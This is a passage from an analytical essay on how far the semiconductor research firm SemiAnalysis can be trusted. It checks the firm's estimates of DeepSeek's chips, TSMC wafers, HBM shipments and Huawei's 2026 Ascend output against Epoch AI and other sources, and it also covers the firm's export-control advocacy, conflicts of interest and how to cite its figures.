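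*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, is more careful. It mentions "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips and says that some are subject to export controls. The committee recommended expanding the controls and enforcing them better. Its leaders also asked Nvidia to identify customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia answered that it follows the government's directions "to the letter".

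The main objection to the firm's estimate concerns those 10,000 H100s, because DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s. Allen acknowledges that the analyst Ben Thompson found strong evidence for this in V3's design, which makes the most of chips with slow connections. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to design it that way. Allen replies that this shows DeepSeek used many H800s but doesn't rule out its having other chips. DeepSeek would also have had a reason to hide any H100s, since admitting to them would mean admitting to a violation of US law. Allen relies on SemiAnalysis for the number of H100s, because neither argument provides one.

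The House Select Committee on China later obtained better evidence from Nvidia's own documents, which its chairman, John Moolenaar, used in a January 2026 letter described in the committee's press release *Moolenaar* (2026). The letter quotes an internal Nvidia report that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours, according to NTD's *Nvidia Helped Chinese DeepSeek AI Firm Now Linked to Military*. DeepSeek's paper gives the same number, and Nvidia may have copied it from there. The number also covers a single training run, so it neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 50,000 chips.

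### The firm as an advocate

SemiAnalysis also argues for particular policies, often in the same articles as its estimates. It has mainly called for tighter controls on the equipment and memory that China needs to make its own chips.

In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated that Huawei's network of chip factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. US rules restricted sales to named factories, so a company could open another factory next door under a different name. In one case, an automated overhead track carried wafers between two SMIC buildings, only one of which was on the US blacklist. SemiAnalysis argued that the government should treat all factories in China as interchangeable.

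SemiAnalysis discussed requiring a US license for any equipment containing American parts or technology that was sold to restricted companies. The existing threshold was 25% American content, and lowering it to 0% would let Washington also block sales by Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The firm thought this could stop Chinese expansion immediately, but acknowledged that it would do serious diplomatic harm.

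American equipment makers had warned that tighter rules would hurt them, and two California lawmakers wrote that some companies risked a "death spiral". SemiAnalysis replied that the two years since the first controls had been among the best in the equipment makers' history. But it attributed the rise in their profit margins mainly to China, where buyers rushed to stock up before the rules tightened. The results therefore don't show how the companies would do if the government closed the loopholes in the controls.

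The firm's better evidence suggests that equipment makers can replace lost customers. Lam Research recovered within a year after the rules cut off its largest Chinese customer, and the finance chief of Applied Materials told investors that equipment it couldn't ship to China would go elsewhere. Allen (2025) made a similar case in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, without naming SemiAnalysis. He quoted the finance chief of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, as saying that the company bases its forecasts on global demand for wafers, wherever they are made.

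By September 2025 SemiAnalysis was focusing on memory. It wanted the government to blacklist CXMT, extend controls to the Chinese companies that package HBM, work more closely with South Korea and block all HBM from entering China. It also said that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. SemiAnalysis says it disclosed this privately in late January 2025, a claim for which it is the only source, and published it later. The companies' revenue then returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis believes the shipments stopped, but it adds that smuggling may continue through other channels.

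The firm favors only some restrictions. It accepted sales of the H20 to China but opposed sales of more powerful chips, at least until Huawei could mass-produce something comparable to the best H20. It also criticized the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, called it "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", since large American cloud companies could get permission to build abroad much more easily than their foreign competitors. They thought the rule would be justified if AI soon decided which country led the world, but would only harm American companies if AI took longer to matter.

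The firm's data supported part of the case for the rule. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 panel discussion, Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, which he called "a significant red flag". Patel also expected the rule to reduce Nvidia's sales, because the West lacked the data center space for all the chips that other countries could no longer buy. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, was less worried, and expected companies with real demand to get their licenses. He also told another panelist that "no one really knows" what share of the chips in these countries ended up serving China.

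Critics of the controls can also quote Patel. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out both sides without taking one. For the skeptics' case, it quotes his podcast remark that "China will win because of these restrictions long-term", because they push China to build its own chip industry. It also quotes his condition that this holds unless AI has a large effect in the short term. In favor of the controls, the brief cites Patel's point that a country needs a great deal of computing power to use an AI model widely, even after the model is trained. It also cites SemiAnalysis's equipment data against the toolmakers.

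## How far can a paywalled estimate be trusted?

Outsiders can test some of SemiAnalysis's figures without buying its institutional models if they can estimate the same quantity from other evidence. For example, Epoch AI compared SemiAnalysis's figures for TSMC's output of 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 with its own counts, which it derives from TSMC's revenue at $20,000 a wafer.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue | Epoch AI's count | SemiAnalysis's count | Epoch AI higher by | Price at which the counts would match |
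|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Over the whole year the gap is about 8%. An average price of about $21,600 would close it, which is within Epoch AI's range of $17,000–22,000. Epoch AI also suspects that its price causes the gap, since it used the same price all year even though TSMC's mix of products and customers changes.

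This is an independent check because Epoch AI did not use SemiAnalysis's wafer counts to get its own. But Epoch AI's methodology gives no source for the $20,000. SemiAnalysis also lists company filings among the inputs to its foundry model, so both counts may start from TSMC's revenue. If they do, the comparison mostly tests the price.

The test is also weak evidence about AI chips. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometer wafers than Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined. Those four took only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025, but about 90% of the world's HBM by value. A firm could therefore count TSMC's wafers accurately and still be wrong about the number of finished AI chips.

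For memory there is a weaker check, on the 7 million HBM stacks that the firm says Samsung shipped to China in December 2024. To value them, Epoch AI assumes 16 gigabytes a stack and $12–15 a gigabyte:

7 million × 16 × $12–15 ≈ $1.3–1.7 billion

Epoch AI also estimated the whole HBM market for that quarter at $7.5 billion and subtracted what the four American designers used, leaving about $2.65 billion, enough to cover Samsung's shipments. But the four designers had used roughly two thirds of the market all year, so the remainder was already $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter. It grew by only about $1 billion, less than the shipments were worth. The firm's figure is plausible, but the remainder isn't enough to confirm it because it also includes other buyers' purchases and Epoch AI's errors.

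Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree far more closely on Huawei's output in 2025 than on wafers, where their estimates differ by 8%. But the Huawei match is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because Epoch AI based its number largely on SemiAnalysis's, and any mistake by SemiAnalysis would appear in both.

### The forecast for Huawei in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could not make "even 1 million" Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their lower figure of 250,000–300,000 assumed that Huawei would have only Chinese HBM, with no smuggling.

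A 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei gives a median estimate of 1.5 million chips for the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected the same number.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably not HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | old stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
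| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

(Epoch AI gives the total in H100e. The split follows from its rating of a 950 at about half an H100.)

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory than HBM. The evidence is indirect. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, and in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The 750,000 figure is a shipping plan reported by Tom's Hardware, not a count of chips made.

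Patel and colleagues had considered this kind of memory and judged it "not suitable for the leading language models". They may have been right about a chip that has to run every stage of a model's work, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of computation but puts less strain on memory. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can handle the stage that produces the answer. Oddly, the firm's article mentions "disaggregated serving", which means running these stages on separate chips, among the ways Chinese companies had adapted to shortages.

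How badly the forecast missed depends on how strictly one reads its condition. Without any foreign HBM, Epoch AI's medians give 990,000 chips, just under the firm's ceiling. But the firm's condition was no *more* foreign HBM, which leaves Huawei free to use what it already had. SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI started from the firm's own figure of 13 million stacks, assumed that Huawei got 80% of them, and subtracted what it had used, allowing for a fifth of the memory to be lost in packaging:

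13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks received

(300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7.6 million stacks used

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses. With those, Huawei could make about 1.27 million chips in 2026 without any smuggling. SemiAnalysis had expected output to fall below the 2025 level without smuggling, so it seems to have been wrong about the direction of the change as well.

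SemiAnalysis did better on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is close to SemiAnalysis's 250,000–300,000, although Epoch AI assumes less memory per chip. Again, the estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis for how many wafers CXMT would devote to HBM.

Some evidence also bears on whether SMIC can make enough dies, which SemiAnalysis expected and McGuire doubted. Each 950 has two processor dies, so if Huawei makes about 1.07 million 950s and SMIC supplies the dies, SMIC must produce more than 2 million working dies. That would support SemiAnalysis, though the 950's dies are much smaller than the 910C's and easier to make without defects.

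The difference is smaller when measured in computing power. Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e is about two thirds more than its estimate for 2025, but under 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share is only 6%. Anyone who cited SemiAnalysis to argue that Huawei was far behind Nvidia was still right. But Patel and colleagues also wrote that Nvidia and AMD would have "effectively 0 competition in China" once the stockpiled memory ran out. That claim is hard to defend given 750,000 chips that don't need HBM.

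The forecast has probably failed, but the year isn't over, and the best evidence against it is Huawei's reported shipping plans. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, and it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. To produce that estimate, Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors, treated their revenue above a normal level as smuggled HBM, and assumed a price per gigabyte and a share for Huawei.

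### What outsiders can't check

A reader who doubts Epoch AI's wafer count can change the price and see how the count changes. Only institutional customers could try something similar with SemiAnalysis's count, and even they can't check the private conversations that inform it. Other firms' estimates can be just as hard to check. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom, which arranges the manufacturing of Google's chips, used 96,000 wafers of packaging capacity in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google's chips. Epoch AI said it was difficult to explain the difference because the bank's method isn't public.

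Revisions are also hard to follow. In the September 2025 article, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to process 257,000 memory wafers a month in 2026. Epoch AI cites later SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, or 8.6% of its capacity. That implies a total capacity of about 350,000 wafers a month, more than a third higher than the earlier forecast. SemiAnalysis may have raised its forecast, or one number may be an average for the year and the other a year-end rate. The September article also says that CXMT would reach 300,000 by the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 257,000 the year after. A subscriber to the model might be able to explain these differences.

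Many of SemiAnalysis's public figures have no error range. For example, the firm put Huawei's 2025 output of 910Cs at 653,000, which looks precise to the nearest thousand. It did run several scenarios for CXMT's production, but a scenario shows what would follow from an assumption, not how likely the assumption is.

And several citations may rest on one estimate, as they probably do for DeepSeek's chips and GPT-4's training compute.

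### Reasons to take the firm seriously

The firm's models are very detailed, which helps expose errors. Because the accelerator model ties wafers, packaging and memory to finished chips, a badly wrong number in one place should conflict with the others. An analyst who only divides revenue by price has no such check. Counting dies and memory separately also let the firm see that Huawei had more dies than it could use.

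Paying customers give the firm a reason to be accurate. Its revenue was on course to pass $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to LongPort. Patel says "Every major company in the world pays for our data and reports". Some of these customers make or buy the chips the firm counts. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold, and would notice if the firm's number was far off.

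That discipline is probably weakest on the questions that matter most to export-control policy. American customers can't check an estimate of Huawei's output against their own records. Investors may also be content with a forecast that gets the direction right early, even if the number is off by 30%, whereas a number repeated in a policy paper has to be right. Renewals leave no public record of past mistakes.

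### Clients and investments

The firm has commercial ties to many of the companies it covers. The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. LongPort's summary of the profile says that Nvidia is a client and that Patel owns shares in about 20 startups, including the AI lab Thinking Machines Lab and the chip company Enfabrica. SemiAnalysis also sells consulting and technical due diligence to people deciding where to invest.

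The clearest overlap concerns Fluidstack, which rents out computing power. Patel set up an investment vehicle to raise money for it, and SemiAnalysis rated it Gold in its ranking of such companies. A former employee alleges in a lawsuit that Patel asked for internal information about Fluidstack to use in SemiAnalysis's research, and that the employee was fired for refusing. Patel alleges in a counterclaim that the firing was for misconduct. Both sides declined to comment. Some worried clients asked how SemiAnalysis handles their information, and LongPort reports that the firm planned to commission an outside review.

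None of this shows that a tie has changed an estimate, and Patel and his firm have sometimes published things that companies they have ties to would probably not welcome. Prime Intellect, another company Patel has invested in, got only a Bronze rating. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive praised the firm's chip benchmark on stage, and several days later Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Information also reports Patel's account that Nvidia briefly blacklisted him from its events for publishing its plans in advance. Patel and colleagues have also called the argument for selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China "a false narrative".

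The firm's policy views are another possible source of bias. It wanted tighter controls on HBM, and its forecast for 2026 was too low, which made those controls look more effective. It is impossible to tell from one miss whether that was more than chance. A reader should still ask which of the firm's interests could affect a given estimate. Patel's investment in Fluidstack matters for a ranking of cloud companies, but it is hard to see how it would affect a count of Huawei's chips.

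### Anthropic's correction

Estimates of the computing power a lab used to train a model are less certain than counts of the lab's chips. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

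This shouldn't count against SemiAnalysis in particular. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day about outside estimates in general, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, names no estimator.

One outside estimator did respond. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, on about 50,000 H100s' worth of hardware. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov halved the hardware to about 25,000 H100s and now guessed that Anthropic had used a more precise number format, which runs at half the speed on the same chips. The two changes cut the total to a quarter:

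3 × 10^26 × ½ × ½ = 7.5 × 10^25 operations

So even with a perfect count of Anthropic's chips, the training figure could be far off. Nesov also pointed out that the disclosure covers "most" of the year's models, and that the largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

If public estimates of training compute are too high, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 will seem to cover models that actually fall below it. According to IT之家, McCandlish said such a threshold could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June.

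### How to cite a SemiAnalysis figure

Anyone who quotes one of the firm's numbers should record five things:

1. **The date of publication.** The firm revises its numbers, sometimes without a public explanation.
2. **The year the number covers.** The Council on Foreign Relations article that gave the firm's 2026 forecast for Huawei as a 2025 figure went wrong here.
3. **The unit.** A 910C contains two dies, so a count of dies is twice the number of chips they could make. H100e measures computing power and can move differently from either count.
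4. **The conditions.** "Without more foreign HBM" and "assuming no smuggling" were both essential to the forecast for 2026.
5. **Where any second source got its number.** If it cites SemiAnalysis, or uses the firm's figures as inputs, it isn't an independent check. Epoch AI is independent of the firm on TSMC's wafers but only partly so on Huawei.

A careful citation of the Huawei forecast might read: "In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could make 250,000–300,000 finished 910C chips in 2026 if it had only Chinese-made HBM and no smuggled supply."
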